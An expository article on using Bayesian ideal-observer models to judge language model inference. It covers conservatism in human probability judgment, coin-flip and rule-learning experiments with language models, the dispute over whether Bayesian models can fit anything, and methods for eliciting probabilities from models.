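# Bayesian models of cognition as a standard for judging language model inference

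## The ideal observer and its use in the study of minds

Bayesian models of cognition treat judgment under uncertainty as a problem in probability theory. A modeller specifies how plausible each possible state of the world is before any evidence arrives (the prior) and how probable the evidence would be under each state (the likelihood), then uses Bayes' rule to compute how plausible each state should be afterwards. Psychologists began comparing people's judgments with the results in the 1960s, and researchers now do the same with large language models. Both comparisons use an *ideal observer*, a calculation that makes the best possible judgment from a stated prior, likelihood and goal. An ideal observer can still be wrong, because the evidence is sometimes insufficient even when it is fully used.

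### Two bags of poker chips

The usual laboratory task is small enough to do by hand. Two bags each hold many poker chips. One bag is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and the other is 30 per cent red and 70 per cent blue. Someone picks a bag at random, without showing which, and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. The task is to judge the probability that they came from the mostly red bag. The psychologist Ward Edwards posed essentially this problem in 1968, and *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a 2019 handbook chapter by Benjamin, works through the answer.

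The *prior* is belief before the evidence, here 1/2 for each bag. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis: a mostly red bag yields eight reds and four blues with probability 0.231, a mostly blue one with probability 0.008. The *posterior* is belief after the evidence, and Bayes' rule gives it as

P(red bag | chips) = P(chips | red bag) × P(red bag) ÷ [P(chips | red bag) × P(red bag) + P(chips | blue bag) × P(blue bag)]

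which comes to about 0.97.

The calculation is easier with odds. Dividing Bayes' rule for one bag by Bayes' rule for the other shows that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. That leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.97.

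Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, start at 0 when the bags are equally likely. Every red chip adds 0.85 and every blue chip subtracts 0.85, so only the surplus of red over blue matters. Two reds out of two are therefore as strong evidence as 51 reds out of 100, which most people find absurd. The prior sets the starting value. If only three bags in ten were mostly red, the log odds would start at −0.85, and the same twelve chips would give a posterior of 0.93.

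The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next observation, averaged over hypotheses weighted by their posterior. In this example, the next chip is red with probability 0.97 × 0.7 + 0.03 × 0.3, or about 0.69. The *goal* determines how the observer uses the posterior. If the goal is to name the bag correctly, an ideal observer picks the red one and is wrong about one time in thirty. If wrongly naming the red bag were fifty times as bad as wrongly naming the blue one, the best answer would be "blue", even though the posterior would be the same.

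### What people answer

Edwards reports that most people say something like 70 or 80 per cent. Phillips and Edwards ran three experiments on judgments of this kind in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966). Their subjects usually moved from prior to posterior by less than Bayes' rule requires, which psychologists call *conservatism*. The shortfall did not depend on the prior, stayed constant as the data accumulated, and shrank when each datum was less informative. Subjects came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale.

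*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, shows how large the shortfall can be. It includes a small experiment written up by the same pair, in which five undergraduates watched twenty chips come out of a bag one at a time and revised their probability estimate after each. They did this for 24 sequences without feedback. Where Bayes' rule gives more than 0.999, they answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Four of the five were consistent enough for a one-parameter formula to fit their answers. The formula raises the likelihood ratio to some power below one, then applies Bayes' rule as usual, which is equivalent to treating the bags as closer to 50:50 than they are. One student, facing 70:30 bags, answered as an ideal observer would for bags somewhere between 51:49 and 55:45.

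A second experiment in the same report, with fifteen students, tested whether the answer scale caused the conservatism. Probabilities stop at 1, and people may dislike giving answers near that limit. One group divided a hundred washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, another spoke odds aloud, and a third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The three groups behaved as though the 70:30 bags were 55:45, 56:44 and 57:43, respectively. So the answer scale explains only a little of the conservatism.

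In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) estimated as a rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to revise their opinions as much as they should after one. Answers to the twelve-chip problem fit this estimate. An answer of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, which a surplus of one red chip would justify, but the actual surplus is four. An answer of 80 per cent corresponds to a surplus of about 1.6 chips. Edwards thought people erred mainly in combining the evidence, since they seemed to understand well enough what each chip meant on its own.

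Fifty years of further experiments have confirmed the direction of the effect but complicated its details. Benjamin pooled 147 problems with equal priors from 14 papers and regressed people's log odds on the correct log odds. An ideal observer would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. Studies that varied only the number of chips all found that underinference gets worse as the sample grows, which is hard to reconcile with the constancy that Phillips and Edwards reported. Later work mostly agrees with them about the effect of how informative each chip is. The five students of 1965 had shown hardly any difference between 70:30 and 60:40 bags, but the sample was small and the two kinds of bag were mixed in random order.

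### A problem, a procedure and a mechanism

The formula with a power below one fits people's answers, but nobody supposes that the students were computing powers in their heads. Edwards's report describes the model as too crude to be plausible. A mathematical model can therefore describe people's judgments without describing the steps that produce them.

Most cognitive scientists follow David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with birds. At the *computational* level, researchers ask what problem the system faces and what the ideal solution is, which for flight means studying aerodynamics. The *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps that approximate the solution, such as the flapping or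 soaring of different species. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts, which are muscle, bone and feather in a bird, neurons in a brain, and artificial units and weights in a language model.

Bayesian models belong to the computational level. The method used at this level is *rational analysis*, which the psychologist John Anderson developed in a 1990 book. The researcher specifies the problem that the environment poses, derives the best solution, and predicts that behaviour will be close to it, on the grounds that evolution or learning has pushed behaviour in that direction. The prediction covers the output for a given input, but not the process that produces it.

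Three people could all answer 0.97 to the chip problem by different methods. The first multiplies the likelihoods on paper. The second keeps a tally, adding one for each red chip and subtracting one for each blue, and looks up the total in a table. The third estimates the answer from experience, having played thousands of rounds with feedback. One Bayesian model fits all three equally well, but it doesn't distinguish between their methods. The differences show up if the bags are changed to 60:40. The first person can carry on as before, the second needs a new table, and the third keeps giving the old answers, at least for a while.

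The same gap arises in comparisons between people and machines. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a model can match people at the computational level, solving the same task equally well, while using quite different representations and search strategies. They therefore hold that fit to behaviour is never enough by itself to make a model an explanation of how people think.

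Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because any choice of where one level ends and the next begins has to be justified. Ku and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the algorithm and its physical realisation are hard to separate in a neural network. The distinction that matters for judging inference is between the ideal solution and the levels below it. This is the clearest of the distinctions, since one can compute the posterior for the chip problem without looking at any system.

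### Language models and the case for a Bayesian benchmark

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words and parts of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that training starts with next-token prediction. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually follows in the training text, which often runs to trillions of words. To produce text, the system selects a likely token, appends it and repeats. A second stage, post-training, uses sample conversations and human rankings of answers to train the model to follow instructions.

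Many current models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers. Since each new token becomes part of the input for the next, the model can work through long serial calculations that would not fit into one pass through the network. On the chip problem, it can write out both likelihoods and divide. Millière and Buckner advise against relying on such text as a record of how the model reached its answer, citing experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

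Ku and colleagues justify using Bayes' rule as a standard for language models by starting from the training objective, the one part of a model that its makers fully understand, because they chose it. Predicting text well requires implicit guesses about the events that the words describe, as well as knowledge of which words go together. Consider a text that lists draws from an unknown bag, "red, red, blue, red". The best possible probability for the next word is the posterior predictive, so a network that learned to predict such texts perfectly would have to behave as an ideal observer does, whatever its internal workings. A later section discusses when training actually has this result. Bayesian models are the optimal solutions to problems of this form, and they have long been used to explain human perception, language and categorisation. Comparing a language model with them also requires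 only its behaviour, which is useful because the companies that own the leading models do not release the weights.

Ku and colleagues stress that a Bayesian model is a useful benchmark even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the places where the system departs from the model are the ones that need explaining at the algorithmic level or below. Conservatism is the textbook case. People need several chips to revise their beliefs as much as one chip warrants, and nobody could have noticed this, let alone measured it, without first computing how much revision one chip warrants.

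A good example comes from experiments on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time if the correct count was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time if it was 29. Counting has one right answer, so a prior should not affect it. But 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text, and the experimenters had predicted from a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction that a model would do better when the right answer was also a probable piece of text. They found the same effect with a simple cipher, where GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages that were likely sentences and 13 per cent of those that were unlikely strings of words. Later models are far stronger than GPT-4, so these percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful because the pattern of errors suggested a cause, while an error rate alone would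 have shown only that the model counts badly.

This case has two weaknesses. First, post-training optimises the network for things other than predicting text, so the argument that a model should approximate Bayesian prediction because it was trained to predict is weaker for a chatbot than for the raw model it came from. Second, a score may not reflect an ability. Cognitive scientists separate *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion. Ku and colleagues warn that a poor result may come from the wording of the question or the method of testing. Millière and Buckner add that a model can also be right for the wrong reasons, because it saw similar problems in training or picked up a shallow regularity that correlates with the correct answers.

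### Standard and description

A Bayesian model can be used in two ways, and only one of them depends on an account of training, so the first weakness matters less than it seems.

It can serve as a standard of correctness. The chip problem states the prior and the likelihood, so 0.97 is the right answer for a student, a chatbot or anyone else, and how the answerer came to be is beside the point. Or it can serve as a description of how someone judges, and then the test is whether it fits the answers they actually give. Benjamin uses a single formula that shows the two side by side:

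posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When c and d both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, which is the standard. When c is 0.25, the formula gives an answer of 70 per cent for the twelve chips. This is wrong, but it describes many people's answers fairly well. Benjamin notes that the exponents describe the deviations from Bayes' rule but do not explain them.

Descriptive models often leave the prior free as well and infer it from the answers. Ku and colleagues report studies that asked GPT-4 how long something would last in total, given how long it had lasted so far, and used its answers to infer its implicit prior over durations. This is a good way to find out what a system assumes, but it doesn't test whether the system reasons correctly, because the prior comes from the same answers it is supposed to explain. A large part of the dispute over Bayesian psychology, which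 the next section covers, is about how much freedom of this kind a Bayesian model can have before it can fit anything.

Meeting the Bayesian standard and imitating people can require different answers. A language model that answers 75 per cent to the chip problem fails by the standard but imitates a person well. Ku and colleagues cite the opposite case, in which language models chose between gambles. When the models were allowed to reason in writing first, their choices followed expected value almost perfectly. When asked to predict what people would choose, they predicted that people would also be highly rational, but people are much less rational than that.

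### Whom to compare with

Whether an answer is impressive depends on what else could have produced it. A model's *comparison class* is the set of observers it is compared with: the ideal observer, people, and observers that use simpler strategies without Bayes' rule.

The simpler strategies deserve the same attention as the other two, as an old experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows. They used two decks of cards, with a given letter on two thirds of the cards in one deck and one third in the other. They gave three groups of people samples of different sizes, but always in the proportion of two to one. The table compares the median answers, as Benjamin reports them, with those of three calculated observers. The first is ideal, the second reports only the sample proportion, and the third applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio raised to the power 0.25.

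| Sample | Ideal observer | Median person | Sample proportion | Bayes' rule with power 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 8 against 4 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40 against 20 | 0.999999 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

All three rows fit the explanation that people reported the proportion. The middle row would also fit cautious Bayesians, who lean the right way but not far enough, but the other two rows would not. A cautious Bayesian would be nearly certain after sixty cards, and the median person's answer had not changed. The students of 1965 had done something similar to reporting the proportion. With the 60:40 bags, seven of the ten who answered in odds gave the ratio of red chips to blue chips they had seen.

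Kahneman and Tversky's result is an extreme one. In Benjamin's pooled data, sample size does affect people's judgments, but only about half as much as the sample proportion, whereas an ideal observer would give the two equal weight. Most people are therefore neither cautious Bayesians nor pure reporters of proportions, and researchers needed problems on which those strategies give different answers to discover this. Shah and colleagues call for language models to be tested in the same way, because a good match by one candidate strategy shows at most that the model could be using it. A chatbot that answered 0.67 to the middle problem could be following either of the last two columns, and one more question, with forty cards against twenty, would help considerably in identifying which.

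## Choosing a task and computing its Bayesian answer

The chip problem specifies everything an evaluator needs to compute the right answer, but most questions people ask a language model do not. Before calling an answer to one of those questions optimal, the evaluator has to specify the hypotheses, the prior, the likelihood, the goal, and the decision rule that turns a posterior into a response, because changing any of these can change the right answer.

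### From a posterior to a response

Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, work through a small task that needs all five. A participant sees a white bar on a black background and says whether it belongs to category A or category B. The two categories are the hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/2. The likelihood comes from two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 cm, one centered on 10 cm for A-bars and the other on 12 cm for B-bars. The goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, so the decision rule is to name the more probable category.

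For a bar of x centimetres, the posterior log odds of B are 2(x − 11). A bar of 11 cm is equally likely to be A or B, and a bar of 12 cm is a B with probability 0.88. An ideal observer therefore answers "A" below 11 cm and "B" above it.

Suppose a participant switches at 11.55 cm instead. They may believe that three bars in four are A-bars, or they may have the right prior but mind wrongly saying "B" three times as much as wrongly saying "A". Both explanations put the cutoff at 11.55 cm, so no number of A-or-B answers can distinguish them. We can distinguish them by asking the participant how probable it is that an 11 cm bar is a B-bar. The answer should be 0.25 if they have the wrong prior and 0.5 if they mind the two errors unequally.

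The decision rule needs the same care. A bar of 11.5 cm is a B with probability 0.73. Someone who always names the more probable category will be right about such bars 73 per cent of the time. Someone with the same posterior who says "B" on 73 per cent of occasions, which psychologists call probability matching, will be right only 61 per cent of the time. The software that runs a language model often picks each word at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. When it does, a single answer of "A" to that bar is weak evidence that the model's posterior is wrong.

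### A coin of unknown bias

With a coin, the prior alone can decide whether an answer is right. Let θ be the probability that the coin lands heads. The hypotheses are now all the values between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve over that range. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose height at θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1)

The numbers α and β set the curve's shape. When both are 1, the curve is flat, which makes every bias equally plausible (a uniform prior). When both are 20, it peaks at 0.5, with about 95 per cent of its weight between 0.35 and 0.65.

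The likelihood of a particular sequence with k heads in n flips is θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying it by the prior just adds the exponents:

posterior ∝ θ^(α+k−1) × (1−θ)^(β+n−k−1)

This is another Beta distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + n − k in place of β. Its mean is the posterior predictive:

P(next flip is heads) = (α + k) ÷ (α + β + n)

The prior thus acts like a stock of imaginary earlier flips, α heads and β tails, which the observer adds to the real ones. The order of the flips drops out and only the totals matter. (Some prompts in *BayesBench* (2026), the multi-turn benchmark of that name, supply those totals before asking for the next flip.)

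After 7 heads in 10 flips, a uniform prior predicts heads on the next flip with probability 8/12, or 0.67. A Beta(20,20) prior predicts 27/50, or 0.54. So an answer of 0.54 is correct under the Beta(20,20) prior but an error under the uniform one. The table also includes a prior that leans towards heads and two more sets of flips.

| Prior | No flips yet | 7 heads in 10 | 3 heads in 10 | 70 heads in 100 |
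|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Beta(20,20), probably fair | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Beta(7,3), leaning to heads | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

After a hundred flips, the three priors give nearly the same answer, so long sequences are good for testing updating and short ones for revealing the prior. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's prior can work it out from two answers and test the updating with a third. For example, a model might answer 0.70 before any flips and 0.50 after 3 heads in 10. If it follows the formula with a Beta prior, that prior must be Beta(7,3), and its answer after 20 heads in 100 must be 27/110, or about 0.25. An answer of 0.40 would mean the model has made an error that its prior can't explain.

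### Where the reference comes from

The posterior that an evaluator computes for comparison is the *reference posterior*, and the numbers in it can come from three places.

The evaluator can build the process that generates the data. For example, a computer draws a bias from a stated Beta distribution, flips a simulated coin with that bias, and gives the model both the distribution and the flips. The reference posterior is then exact, so any different answer to the problem as posed is wrong. This test provides little evidence about how the model handles questions whose generating process nobody can write down, which include most questions people ask in practice. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model worked it out, because coin problems are common in statistics textbooks.

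Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the model for its prior and likelihoods, apply Bayes' rule to them and compare the result with the model's stated posterior. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives an invented medical example that could be used for this test. A blood test detects 99.5 per cent of lung cancers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.005 to only 0.33 for a 30-year-old man, and from 1/3 to 0.98 for a 90-year-old lifelong smoker.

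Suppose a model answers 0.98 for the 30-year-old. If it also states a prior of 1/3 for him, its probabilities are consistent, but the prior is far too high. If it states a prior of 0.005, the prior is reasonable, but the model has updated incorrectly. Comparing the answer with the model's own numbers reveals only the second error. This comparison therefore tests *coherence*, the agreement of a set of probabilities with the rules of probability, but can't show that the beliefs are accurate. A later section covers tests built on coherence.

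The last option is a probabilistic model that someone has fitted to people or written for the question. Bowers and Davis discuss a study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told students a man's current age, such as 18, 61 or 96, and asked them to predict his lifespan. The Bayesian answer used a prior from real lifespan statistics and assumed that people report the median of the posterior. The students' predictions were often close to this answer. This approach extends Bayesian comparison to everyday questions, and researchers can also write a small probabilistic program for an open-ended one. However, when a language model's answers disagree with such a reference, the person who wrote the reference may have made the mistake. If the researcher fitted the reference to human answers, agreement shows that the language model resembles people, who may also be wrong.

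### Biased priors and faulty updating

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) applied the coin model to small language models with public weights, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They measured the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word, then rescaled the two to add up to 1. To even out the effects of wording, they averaged over 50 versions of the prompt, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on".

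Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. The researchers then stated the bias outright, in sentences of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100.

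The score was the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a coin, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of heads. A model that answers 0.70 when the prompt states a 20 per cent chance of heads scores 0.50.

Examples worked better than statements. As few as three flips in the prompt brought the answers noticeably closer to the coin's real bias, and more flips brought them closer still, but a gap remained even after a hundred. Model size made little difference. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was often further off than the smaller ones.

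Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The evidence for poor priors is direct, since the models favoured heads before they had seen any flips. The claim about updating rests on a harder experiment. The researchers generated 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a bias of 0.75 and the rest from one with a bias of 0.25, and followed the model's prediction along the sequence. The formula above didn't fit. A version with forgetting fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Before each new flip it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ:

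α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα
β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ

With γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, which is hard to accept for the lower values. As flips accumulate, the discounted counts approach a total of 1/(1−γ), which is about eleven flips for the Mistral model and one and a half for the Gemma model. The latest flip carries 69 per cent of the weight in the Gemma model, so it mostly predicts that the coin will repeat its last result.

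A biased prior can't explain this behaviour, because even with γ at 0.91, less than 1 per cent of the prior's original weight is left after 50 flips. So if the forgetting is an error, the error is in how the model updates.

Whether it is an error depends on what the observer may assume about the coin. The whole sequence should contain about 50 heads, so an observer who starts with a uniform prior and assumes the coin is fixed ends with an estimate of 0.50. An observer who knows that the coin was swapped halfway uses only the last 50 flips and ends at about 0.26, close to the true bias. The fixed-coin formula is therefore optimal for a different problem from the one that produced the flips. Some forgetting is sensible if coins can change, but Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to each model's answers afterwards rather than deriving it from an assumption about how often coins change, so γ describes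 the answers. They say they are testing whether the models' predictions look Bayesian, and they do not claim that the models are Bayesian.

All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. Telling a bad prior from bad updating is equally hard at any model size.

### References with extra information

A reference can be unfair if it uses facts that the model never received. The simplest example is scoring a model against a coin's true bias when the prompt doesn't state it. Suppose the true bias is 0.2 and the prompt shows three flips. An ideal observer with a uniform prior will miss the true bias by 0.12 on average, because three flips contain too little information. After a hundred flips, that average error falls to about 0.03. In experiments like Gupta's, this unavoidable error accounts for part of the gap that remains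 after a few flips. A fair reference is the posterior predictive of an ideal observer who has seen the same prompt.

The problem is subtler in rule learning. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked language models to work out hidden rules from example inputs and outputs. The rules were 100 short programs that operate on lists of numbers, 46 formal languages (one consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs), and an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods a consumer prefers. For each kind of rule, they adapted a Bayesian model from earlier research.

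- For programs, the hypotheses are *metaprograms*, which are instructions for building a program. The prior is proportional to the geometric mean of two preferences for simplicity, one for simple metaprograms and one for simple resulting programs. The likelihood measures how well the program reproduces the examples and allows for some noise.
- For formal languages, the hypotheses are grammars or small probabilistic programs, and the prior favours short ones.
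- For the equation, the form is known and the unknowns are its parameters. These have standard priors, including a Beta distribution, and an approximate method finds the posterior.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, started ahead of the Bayesian models on programs and languages, probably because of what it had learned in training. Its performance peaked at 10 examples, while the Bayesian models kept improving up to 100.

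Geng and colleagues state that their Bayesian models are optimal only if the true rule is among the hypotheses. That assumption gives the Bayesian learner a lot of information. For programs, it searches a space that is supposed to contain the answer, with a prior suited to it, whereas a language model has to guess from the prompt what sorts of rule are likely. The scoring of programs may widen the gap between the two, because the Bayesian learner favours simple programs from the start, and another copy of GPT-4o graded the proposed rules out of 10, with half the marks for correctness and half for simplicity.

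The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret. The plateau at 10 examples is better evidence of a real weakness, though a learner whose hypotheses leave out the true rule would also stop improving. A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. When GPT-4o could choose its own test inputs, it did better on all three kinds of rule and kept improving with more data, so it could evidently express better rules than the ones it had found from examples it didn't choose. A fresh copy of GPT-4o did worse when given the same inputs and outputs without having chosen them, so better data can't explain the whole improvement.

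### The charge that Bayesian models can fit anything

Cognitive scientists had argued about freely chosen references long before anyone tested a language model. The title of Bowers and Davis's article compares Bayesian explanations to just-so stories, which are invented afterwards to explain why things are as they are. They argue, with an example for each component, that modellers adjust every component of the ideal observer until it matches the behaviour, and then report that the behaviour is close to optimal.

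Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. One Bayesian account explains this with a prior that favours slow speeds, though its creators admitted they had no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Defenders of the approach replied that a prior that rises at high speeds would fit that result too.

The likelihood was the flexible part of the Bayesian Reader, a model of reading. The model's first version couldn't explain why a brief glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognise "table", so a later version represented letters differently.

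Bowers and Davis use goalkeepers as their example for utilities, which define the goal by assigning a value to each outcome. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. One analysis treated jumping early as rational by assuming that goalkeepers also want to avoid the embarrassment of standing still while a goal goes in. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the same theorists would have called that optimal too.

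The Bayesian answer also depends on which question we assume people are answering. In one reasoning task, people see cards showing A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Many pick A and 2, although logic requires A and 7. Their choice looks reasonable if they are trying to find the cards that would tell them most about whether two rare features are linked. But in closely related tasks, this explanation fits people's choices only if the features are common.

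Bowers and Davis accept that a Bayesian model can serve as a benchmark if the modeller sets the prior, likelihood and goal without regard to the data. They also complain that modellers seldom try rival explanations. In the lifespan study, a rule that used only two remembered cases fitted the students' predictions as well as the full Bayesian model did, although a later study by the model's defenders found evidence against that rule.

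### The reply and the rejoinder

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, argue that behaviour can only be optimal relative to a specified problem. On their account, a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. Experiments can refute that hypothesis but not the general Bayesian framework. The same is true of the germ theory of disease and evolution by natural selection, and scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing useful models.

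They deny that Bayesian models have more adjustable parts than their rivals. The builder of a neural network chooses its architecture, learning method and training examples, and these choices attract less attention because nobody has to write them down as a prior. They note that the researchers in the lifespan study measured the prior separately. They also list several papers that do compare Bayesian models with alternatives, including one that considers seven alternatives.

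In their reply to critics, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. They objected that Bayesians advertise their models as more constrained. They add that a good fit doesn't identify the problem people are solving, since a different prior and likelihood would probably fit equally well. They also ask why so many papers have optimality in their titles if it isn't the point.

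The reply is right that optimality needs a specified problem. This helps an evaluator of language models more than it helps a psychologist, because the evaluator can state the problem in the prompt, while the psychologist has to infer it from the behaviour. The rejoinder applies to that inference.

Zednik and Jäkel suggest another solution for psychology. They list four "tweaks" that modellers use when an ideal observer doesn't fit the data: adding limitations such as noisy eyesight, assuming that people are adapted to a different environment, giving them private priors or loss functions, and making the model itself suboptimal. Different tweaks suggest different mechanisms, so experiments on behaviour and the brain can eventually rule out bad tweaks. They regard the debate about rationality as a distraction from finding those mechanisms. That may be so if the aim is to explain a mind, but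 the view doesn't apply to someone who wants to know whether a language model's answers are right.

### Several meanings of "optimal"

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, argued that researchers had no good reason to treat "probabilistic" and "optimal" as equivalent. (This is Ernest Davis, not Bowers's co-author Colin Davis.) Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), in *Relevant and Robust*, defended the models by saying that "an optimal analysis is not *the* optimal analysis". Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, thought this sidestepped the problem.

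Marcus and Davis's best evidence concerns the decision rule. Some Bayesian models choose the most probable option, some use probability matching and some report the median. Others use a "soft max", which favours the more probable options to an adjustable degree. Two papers on nearly the same task, predicting the path of a bouncing ball, used different rules, and one of them tuned four parameters to the data. Marcus and Davis concede that Goodman's group used one rule consistently in its work on communication, but they found no principle for choosing a rule for a given task.

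The best estimate of a coin's bias depends on the question being asked. After 7 heads in 10 flips, starting from a uniform prior, the most probable bias is 0.70, the posterior median is about 0.68 and the posterior mean is about 0.67. The mean is the probability that the next flip lands heads, and it also minimizes expected squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error. A researcher who picks among the three after seeing the model's answer can call any of them optimal.

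Theorists have even more freedom in choosing the hypotheses. In one experiment on infants and squeaky toys, the researchers assumed that the babies were weighing four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have justified equally well. Frank (2013), a Bayesian modeller replying to a different critic, explains that many people see claims of optimality as unfalsifiable because researchers rarely specify the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

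### When the evaluator sets the process

Much of this criticism no longer applies if the evaluator generates the data, states the process in the prompt and computes the reference before seeing any answers. Nobody can then adjust the prior to suit the results, as happened with moving objects, or add hypotheses that the prompt ruled out. Such a test meets the condition that Bowers and Davis set for a legitimate benchmark, but only for the parts of the process that the prompt describes. If the evaluator draws biases from Beta(20,20) but tells the model only that there is "a coin", the choice of prior is as arbitrary as before, and an answer of 0.67 after 7 heads in 10 is defensible.

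Like people, the model may also fail to take the problem as stated. Bowers and Davis discuss the finding that patients prefer a treatment with 80 per cent survival to one with 20 per cent mortality, although the two are identical. One defence of this preference is that in real life a doctor's choice of words is a hint about the treatment, and people bring this assumption into the laboratory. A language model that has learned from human writing may likewise treat the wording of a puzzle as evidence. The evaluator can still mark its answer wrong for the stated problem. If the evaluator explains the error by giving the model a private prior, they are again free to choose whichever prior fits the answer, unless that prior also predicts answers to new questions, as Beta(7,3) had to do above.

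The objection about untested rival strategies still fully applies. Reporting the sample proportion, which fitted people's answers about the card decks, gives 0.70 after 70 heads in 100 flips, within 0.01 of the Bayesian answer under a uniform prior. After 3 heads in 3 flips, it gives 1, while the Bayesian answer is 0.80.

The goal is the easiest component to forget. If a model is told only to "predict the next flip" of a coin that has landed heads 7 times in 10, it should say "heads" every time to be right as often as possible, but only about two times in three to imitate the coin. Asking for the probability of heads removes this ambiguity.

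## Getting a probability out of a language model

For a coin with 7 heads in 10 flips and a uniform prior, the reference probability of heads on the next flip is 0.67. An evaluator can get a probability from a language model to compare with this in four common ways: read the probability that the network gives to the word "heads", ask the model to write a number, ask in many fresh chats which side will come up and count the answers, or offer bets and see which ones the model takes. Each method gives an *elicited belief*. The methods can give different numbers for the same model and the same coin, so part of any gap from 0.67 may come from the method.

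### Token probabilities

An evaluator can end the prompt where the answer should begin and, with a single query, read the exact probability that the model gives to each possible answer as the next token. This requires access to the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities along with the text.

Probabilities read directly from a language model are exact, but they can mislead. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.06 to "heads" as the next word, 0.02 to "tails" and most of the rest to "The", because it usually answers in full sentences. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for heads, but that figure is based on only 8 per cent of the probability for the next word. Evaluators should check how much probability the listed answers had before rescaling.

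The figure is also the probability that the model answers "heads", which may differ from its probability that the coin lands heads. The multi-turn *BayesBench* asks models to "Predict the next flip" and treats the probability of the heads option as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. As the previous section noted, the best response is always to name the more likely side, so the wording may explain some of the larger models' overconfidence on the benchmark.

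This problem is smallest for models without post-training. They continue text, so the probabilities they give to the next word after "the coin landed on" are a forecast of the flip. Token probabilities also suit large comparisons of open models, because reading thousands of exact probabilities takes little compute.

### Rotating the options

Evaluators often label the answers A and B and read the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. Models tend to favour some positions whatever the answers are, so evaluators usually correct for this by asking again with the answers swapped.

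Suppose a model's true log odds for heads are 1.0, a probability of 0.73, and labelling an answer A adds 0.5 to its log odds. The measured log odds for heads are then 1.5 when heads is option A and 0.5 when tails is option A. Averaging the two cancels the bias and gives 1.0.

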